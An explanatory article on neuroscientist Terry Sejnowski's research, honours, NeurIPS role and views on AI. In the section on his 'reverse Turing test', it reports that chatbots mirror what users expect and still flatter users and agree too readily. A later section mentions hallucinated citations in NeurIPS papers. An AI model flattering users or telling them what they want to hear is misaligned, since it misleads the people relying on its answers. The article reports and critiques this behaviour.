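Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the total future reward predicted at that time, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error, d(t), is positive when things turn out better than expected. This version comes from *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997). The 1996 paper numbers the time steps differently and omits g, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

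Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1, g is 1, and a light comes on at unpredictable moments, a little before the juice.

| Case | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

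Unexpected juice produces a burst. After learning, the light produces the burst because it raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the juice no longer produces one because it is already predicted. If the juice fails to come, the error is negative, and the neurons should fire less than usual. If g is 0.9 and the juice comes two steps after the light, the burst at the light would be 0.73 instead of 1.

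Schultz's recordings matched all three rows. In the last case, firing dropped when the juice should have come, although nothing happened at that moment to trigger the drop. The model also explained a puzzling result from a task in which one light showed the monkey which lever to press and a second signaled when to press it. Dopamine neurons ignored the second light if it always came exactly one second after the first, because its timing was fully predictable and it gave no new information, but they responded if the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds.

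The same error also adjusts the predictions. Each weight changes by ε × (earlier input) × d, which is Hebb's rule with the broadcast error in place of the receiving neuron's own activity. With ε at 0.5, the first drop of juice raises the prediction for the moment of delivery from 0 to 0.5. On the next trial, the error at delivery is only 0.5, but an error of 0.5 now appears one step earlier, when the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5. Over many trials, the error moves earlier until it occurs at the light.

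This requires a separate weight for every moment after the light, and so some sort of internal clock for each stimulus. Schultz and colleagues conceded that almost nothing was known about how the brain might provide one. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) call temporal-difference learning the dominant theory of reward learning in the brain, but point out that some of its predictions conflict with experiments and that fixed clocks for every stimulus would not scale.

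Sejnowski co-wrote the 1996 paper, which explains how real cells might compute and deliver the error. He did not write the 1997 paper in *Science*, which people often confuse with it. Schultz joined as a co-author for that paper, which reviews his recordings alongside the theory. Most of the data existed before the model, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, though Montague and colleagues also used their theory to predict how people would choose in a simple card game.

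### Waves that circle the sleeping brain

Timing also affects synapses, which tend to strengthen if their input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaken if it arrives just after. Because a signal can take up to 50 milliseconds to travel between distant parts of the cortex, it is hard to explain how their connections strengthen during sleep. This probably happens during sleep spindles, short bursts of 11 to 15 waves a second that other researchers had linked to memory storage. If two regions 20 milliseconds apart fired at the same time, each one's signal would reach the other 20 milliseconds after it fired, and the connection would weaken.

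In *Rotating waves during human sleep spindles organize global patterns of activity* (2016), Muller, Piantoni and colleagues, with Sejnowski as senior author, studied how spindles spread. They used recordings from five epilepsy patients who had electrode grids on the surface of the brain while doctors planned their surgery. For each cycle of a spindle, a program compared the timing of the peak at all the electrodes.

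Of 41,860 cycles, 50.8% rotated around a centre, 15.6% spread outwards from a point, and the rest fitted neither pattern. Among the rotating waves, 69.5% ran from the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, up to the parietal lobe and forward to the frontal lobe. The most common speeds were between 2 and 5 metres a second, and the middle 60% were between 3 and 9, about as fast as signals travel along the fibres that link regions of the cortex. A signal from one region could therefore reach another along with the wave, just as the neurons there were firing, which would strengthen the connection.

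The Salk Institute's press office named the waves "Princess Leia" brainwaves, after the character's coiled hair. The Gruber Foundation says that spindles, which scientists had believed were synchronous, form circular travelling waves. This slightly overstates the finding, since the pattern appeared in half the cycles. Muller and colleagues did not test memory. Their closest evidence of a link to memory, which they called preliminary, was that similar waves recurred through two and a half hours of one patient's sleep. In 2025, *Spatiotemporal dynamics of sleep spindles form spiral waves* provided more direct support, using 256 scalp electrodes and reporting that spiral spindle waves predict how well memories consolidate overnight.

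### How finely can a synapse be set?

How much information a synapse can store depends on how precisely the brain can set its strength. Sejnowski's laboratory and Kristen Harris's at the University of Texas at Austin found a natural experiment for measuring that precision. Most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus sit on spines, small knobs on the receiving cell's branches, and synapses with bigger spine heads are stronger. Occasionally one fibre forms two synapses on the same branch. Both have the same history of activity, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

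Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre from electron microscope images. The block held 287 complete spines and ten pairs of spines that shared both a fibre and a branch, and they added seven pairs from two other rats. The spine heads in each pair were nearly the same size, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. The figure was 0.39 for spines that shared a fibre but sat on different branches.

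The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. A synapse could therefore store 4.7 bits, since 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26. A stricter threshold of 76% gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

Such precision is surprising because these synapses often fail to transmit. By the paper's calculation, a synapse that responds to one pulse in ten would have to average over 1,306 pulses to be this consistent, which would take nearly 22 minutes at one pulse a second.

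The laboratory revised the estimate in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024), which reanalyzed the same block of tissue without assuming a detection threshold. The team sorted 288 spine heads into non-overlapping bins, each as wide as the typical variation within a pair, and counted 24 sizes, give or take 5.4. Each synapse could store 4.59 bits if all sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits. The new method put the variation within pairs at 0.12 instead of 0.083. The ratio of these values is close to the square root of 2, the factor by which two standard formulas for the spread of a pair differ, so the change may reflect the choice of formula more than any difference in the synapses.

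The publicity has been less exact. The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) says that each of the 24 categories held between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, but that is the range for a whole synapse. It also quotes Sejnowski as saying that the brain can store ten times more information than previously thought. According to Neuroscience News, the earlier estimate was one to two bits, so the gain in bits is roughly two- to fivefold. The estimated number of synapse sizes did grow about tenfold, from between two and four to 26, and Thomas Bartol described the 2015 result that way. The precision of both measures depends on a handful of synapse pairs from rats and on using size as a proxy for strength.

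Sejnowski's and Harris's laboratories have since studied the sending side of the synapse, where small packets called vesicles hold the chemical messenger. In 2026 they published two papers on how it changes after long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening that follows intense stimulation. For *Presynaptic Vesicles Supply Membrane for Axonal Bouton Enlargement during Long Term Potentiation*, Kirk, Garcia and colleagues (2026) stimulated slices of rat hippocampus in rapid bursts, preserved them two hours later and compared 154 sending terminals near the stimulating electrode with 141 controls. The stimulated terminals were larger but held fewer vesicles. The membrane of the missing vesicles had about the same area as the terminals' extra surface, which suggests that the terminals grow by absorbing vesicles. A drug that prevents potentiation also prevented both changes.

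The other paper, by Guadalupe Garcia and colleagues in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that the remaining vesicles are less densely packed. Their computer simulations suggest that the looser packing lets vesicles move more easily. The Salk Institute's *How does the brain regulate learning on a cellular level?* (2026) takes this to mean that the brain is "deliberately regulating" individual synapses, and Sejnowski hopes to look for similar changes in Alzheimer's disease. However, the microscope shows each terminal only once, in dead tissue, so nobody watched a vesicle merge into a growing terminal. The main comparison in Kirk and colleagues' paper also came from just two rats.

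## What offices and honours has he held, and what does he say about AI?

While running his laboratory, Sejnowski also did a good deal of administrative work for his field. In 1989 he founded the MIT Press journal *Neural Computation* and became its first editor-in-chief. The Simons Foundation's *Terry Sejnowski* ranks it as the leading journal in neural networks and computational neuroscience. Because he made the final decisions on what it published, he helped decide what counted as good work while the field was still young.

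### Running the largest AI conference

His most powerful office is president of the foundation that organises the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), where AI researchers present their work every December. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) still lists him in that post, and Case Western Reserve University says he has run the conference since 1993. The Transmitter's undated biography, *Terrence Sejnowski*, describes a meeting of more than 1,000 researchers, but that figure is far out of date. Submissions alone rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

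The president doesn't choose what appears at the conference. For the 2026 workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, NeurIPS (2026) recruited 353 reviewers to help its organisers choose 102 of 454 valid proposals. The foundation is responsible for the conference as an organisation, including its compliance with American law, which went badly wrong in March 2026.

On 23 March the conference published a handbook with a link to a US Treasury search tool that covered more sanctions than the law required NeurIPS to apply. Baptista reported for Reuters that the new policy would have banned papers from researchers at any entity under US sanctions, and that China's largest federation for technology professionals responded with a boycott. On 27 March the organisers apologised, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and corrected the link. In April, The Wire China's *The AI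 Science Separation* (2026) reported that CAST, an influential Chinese science organisation, still would not count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when assessing its scientists.

### Advising and teaching

In 2013 Sejnowski joined the advisory committee of the BRAIN Initiative, a multibillion-dollar programme the Obama administration launched to develop new tools for studying the brain. CXOTalk's *Terry Sejnowski* calls him "instrumental" in shaping the initiative, though this is a guest biography for an interview show. The post let him advise on which tools the government should pay for. He has since used some of them, and Case Western Reserve University credits better recording techniques for part of his work on sleep and memory.

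Sejnowski and the engineer Barbara Oakley teach Learning How to Learn, a free online course that nearly 5 million people have taken. Since 2018 he has published two books on learning for students and teachers, and two on AI for general readers, *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018) and *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (2024). He is writing a book about the BRAIN Initiative.

### Academies and prizes

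Sejnowski was elected to the US National Academy of Medicine in 2008, the National Academy of Sciences in 2010 and the National Academy of Engineering in 2011. In 2017 he joined the National Academy of Inventors, which honours academics for their patents and how they are used. Glenn Starkman, a physicist at Case Western Reserve, told the university's magazine that only a "single handful" of people belong to all four. The combination is rare, but the four are not equivalent. The first three work together under a charter from Congress and advise the government, while the inventors' academy is a separate body founded in 2010. In 2025 Sejnowski also joined the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the American Philosophical Society.

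His biggest scientific prize is the 2024 Brain Prize, from Denmark's Lundbeck Foundation. He shared its 10 million kroner, about $1.45 million, with Larry Abbott of Columbia University and Haim Sompolinsky of Harvard and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The foundation cited them for pioneering computational and theoretical neuroscience, for their contributions to understanding the brain, and for "paving the way for the development of brain-inspired artificial intelligence".

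All three trained as physicists. Sompolinsky said this was no accident, because early brain theorists had interesting ideas but lacked a framework for turning them into mathematical models, and physics had one. According to The Transmitter's *Theoretical and computational neuroscientists net 2024 Brain Prize* (2024), Abbott studies how synapses change and how neurons work together in circuits, and Sompolinsky studies how large groups of neurons produce coherent activity. Abbott and Sejnowski both saw the award as recognition for the field.

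The same three had already shared the $500,000 Gruber Neuroscience Prize in 2022 with Emery Neal Brown of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At 78, Sejnowski won the 2025 Pioneer Award from the US National Institutes of Health, a research grant for new and risky projects. It provides $3.5 million over five years to model the circuits behind working memory, which holds information briefly in mind, according to Salk Institute's *Salk scientist Terrence Sejnowski receives 2025 NIH Director’s Pioneer Award* (2025).

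In April 2026 he and Hinton received the first Scientific Breakthrough Award from the World Digital Technology Academy, for the Boltzmann machine and related research. Salk Institute's *Terrence Sejnowski wins inaugural World Digital Technology Academy Award* (2026) quotes the academy as calling their work "the architectural bedrock for deep learning". That description is too strong, because today's large networks learn by backpropagation. Fortune's *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) says the Boltzmann machine proved nowhere near as scalable.

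### The Nobel pact

In 1983, Hinton and Sejnowski thought their work might win the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. They agreed that if only one of them won, he would split the money with the other.

In October 2024 the Nobel committee awarded the physics prize to Hopfield and Hinton, and cited the Boltzmann machine among its reasons. According to the Nobel website's fact page, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton used tools from statistical physics to create the machine in 1983–1985. The passage doesn't mention Sejnowski or David Ackley, Hinton's co-authors on the 1985 paper. Up to three people can share a Nobel Prize, so the committee could have included one more.

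Hinton got the call at one in the morning and immediately emailed Sejnowski to ask where to send him half of the roughly $500,000. Sejnowski turned it down, saying Hinton had won for more than their joint work. This was reasonable, since Hinton had spent decades on neural networks after their collaboration. Hinton eventually persuaded him to let the $250,000 fund an annual prize at NeurIPS, and Sejnowski insisted that it carry both their names. Hinton wants someone to retell the story at every ceremony so that Sejnowski gets credit for his part.

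The terms of the Sejnowski-Hinton Prize changed a good deal between its announcement and its first award. Deschamps (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton to donate some of Nobel winnings*, reported that $10,000 a year would go to teams of two or more researchers under 40 who wrote a paper proposing a new theory of how the brain works. NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025) drops the age limit and the minimum team size. It requires a paper from the past ten years that drew on AI to contribute to theories of the brain and had a significant impact on the NeurIPS community. Rewarding papers that have already proved influential, instead of new ideas from young researchers, is a safer choice but does less for unknown researchers. The sum stayed the same, and at $10,000 a year Hinton's gift would last 25 years even without interest.

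The first winners, in November 2025, were Timothy Lillicrap, Daniel Cownden, Douglas Tweed and Colin Akerman, for a 2016 paper on a problem the founders cared about. Backpropagation sends each error backwards through the same weight that carried the signal forwards. In the NETtalk example, an error signal of 0.096 passed back through a weight of 0.5, so the hidden unit received 0.048. A real synapse carries signals one way, and a separate return path would have no obvious way to match the forward weight of 0.5.

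The winners showed that the return weights don't need to be copies of the forward weights. They used fixed random return weights, and the network learned anyway. If the return weight were 0.2, the hidden unit would receive 0.019, which is too small but has the right sign. If it were −0.2, the hidden unit would at first change in the wrong direction. The method still works because the forward weights gradually come to match the random ones. In the simplest case, a positive return weight makes the hidden unit's activity move in the same direction as the output's error, and the ordinary learning rule pushes the forward weight up. A negative return weight makes them move in opposite directions, which pushes the forward weight down. The two weights end up with the same sign, so the error signal becomes useful, though never exact.

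NeurIPS calls this the first concrete, biologically grounded solution to the problem. Hinton's 1989 version of the Boltzmann machine had already dealt with a related difficulty by letting learning make the weights equal in both directions. Hinton and Sejnowski were both on the seven-person committee that chose the winner.

NeurIPS appears not to have announced a 2026 winner by early December, with the conference due to run until the 13th.

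### The chatbot as mirror

Sejnowski's most distinctive claim about AI dates from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, Sejnowski (2022) compared three interviews with large language models, the networks behind chatbots, to explain why clever people disagreed so sharply about them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google Research, concluded that Google's LaMDA could work out what other people were thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter found OpenAI's GPT-3 clueless. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, decided that LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired him after he told the *Washington Post*.

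Sejnowski suggested that the models were reflecting their interviewers. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person judges whether a machine can pass for human. In Sejnowski's "reverse Turing test", the machine's answers reveal how intelligent the person is and what that person expects to hear. Lemoine had begun by telling LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. Hofstadter had asked nonsensical questions and got nonsensical answers.

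To support this, Sejnowski put some of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3. He first told it only that it was a highly intelligent question-answering bot. When he asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 10 hours and 33 minutes. He then added an instruction to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. GPT-3 did so, and still correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona. With further prompting, it explained that angels cannot occupy space on a pin because they are not physical beings, and worked out that there would be nine planets if Pluto counted as one. It also dismissed "How tall is an ant?" as nonsense because ants vary in size, though most people would think the question deserved a proper answer.

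The experiment is good evidence that Hofstadter had underestimated GPT-3, but much weaker evidence that the model mirrors its interviewer. Sejnowski told GPT-3 what to do with nonsense, but not which questions were nonsensical. GPT-3 had to sort them itself, so it must already have had the ability, which the prompt brought out. The interviews don't fit the claim about intelligence very well either. Hofstadter, a Pulitzer Prize winner, got the silliest answers of the three, and they seem to reflect his expectations more than his intelligence.

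Sejnowski proposed a test of the mirror hypothesis but did not run it in the paper. Human raters would score the intelligence of both the interviewer and the model, and the hypothesis predicts a strong correlation between the scores. But more intelligent interviewers probably ask better questions, which would produce the same correlation if the model had abilities that poor questions don't reveal. A better test would keep the questions the same and vary only what the interviewer seemed to expect.

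He still says that GPT mirrors its user's intelligence, but he has added a way to avoid this. In his autumn 2024 interview with UC San Diego, he said it happens if you don't tell GPT what persona to take. In the Salk Institute podcast, recorded in 2025, he advised users with a medical question to tell ChatGPT that it is the best diagnostician in the world. Otherwise, he warned, it starts giving you what you expect or want to hear.

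That warning applies better to current chatbots than the 2022 experiment does. Developers now train chatbots much more heavily than GPT-3 to answer questions sensibly, and current ones usually notice the problem with a question like the one about the Channel without special instructions. But they can still flatter users and agree with them too readily.

### Hallucination, rules and jobs

A chatbot hallucinates when it makes something up, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, and presents it as fact. In the 2025 podcast, Sejnowski called this a technical problem that hundreds or thousands of people were working on. He said he was sure a solution exists only because brains have already found one. He has long made the same argument about AI in general. In 2024 he told UC San Diego that nature had provided the only proof that problems such as vision and language could be solved,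 and he turned out to be right about those two.

The argument is weaker for hallucination. Sejnowski had remarked moments earlier that people do it too, so nature has at best kept the problem under control. Even if brains had solved it completely, this would show that some system can avoid making things up, not that a language model can. The Transmitter reported that an analysis had found hallucinated citations in many of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, his own conference. Both the authors and the reviewers had missed them.

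Sejnowski said in the podcast that all technologies can do good or harm, so AI needs rules that set boundaries, treaties between countries, and schools that teach what behaviour is acceptable. He did not say what the rules or treaties should contain. A November 2024 post on regulation in his newsletter *Brains and AI* has the subtitle "Balance Risks and Benefits". In 2022 he wrote that language models need to be aligned with human values, and he compared the extra training this takes to the feedback children get from parents and society about good and bad behaviour.

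He is more definite about work. In the podcast he repeated a prediction he dates to 2017, that AI would change people's jobs but not take them. His example was diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. As he tells it, a network and expert doctors each diagnosed images with 92% accuracy, and doctors using the network reached 98%. He called this a 400% improvement. On his figures, the error rate fell by three quarters, from 8% to 2%.

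He named no study. The closest match among well-known early results is from 2016, when Dayong Wang and colleagues trained a network to examine microscope slides of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread there. They measured how reliably it ranked a slide with cancer above one without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.925, a pathologist 0.966, and the two together 0.995. The results support Sejnowski's point, and combining the two helped even more than in his version, but only one pathologist took part, and the scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses.

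A doctor and a machine work well together because they make different mistakes. If the machine improves until it catches nearly everything the doctor would, the doctor adds little to the diagnosis. Results from one generation of software are therefore weak evidence of whether jobs will survive the next. In 2025 Sejnowski called agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, the year's hot topic. His examples were booking flights and restaurants. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, particularly in programming.

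### Will AI and neuroscience keep converging?

Sejnowski thinks AI researchers still have a lot to learn from the brain. In 2024 he pointed out that the models behind ChatGPT do not keep learning while they answer questions, and said they need an equivalent of the hippocampus, which lets people learn throughout their lives. Chatbots have since gained a form of memory by saving notes on past conversations and reading them back, but this generally doesn't change their weights. He also expected AI and neuroscience to keep helping each other, since they now share a mathematical language.

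Others see neuroscience and AI drifting apart. The neuroscientist David Sussillo (2026), in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, traces the two fields' "divergent paths" and considers where they might still meet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) rejects the comparison in its title, yet it suggests, as Sejnowski does, that engineers could improve AI by learning from the brain's great variety of cells and complex connections.
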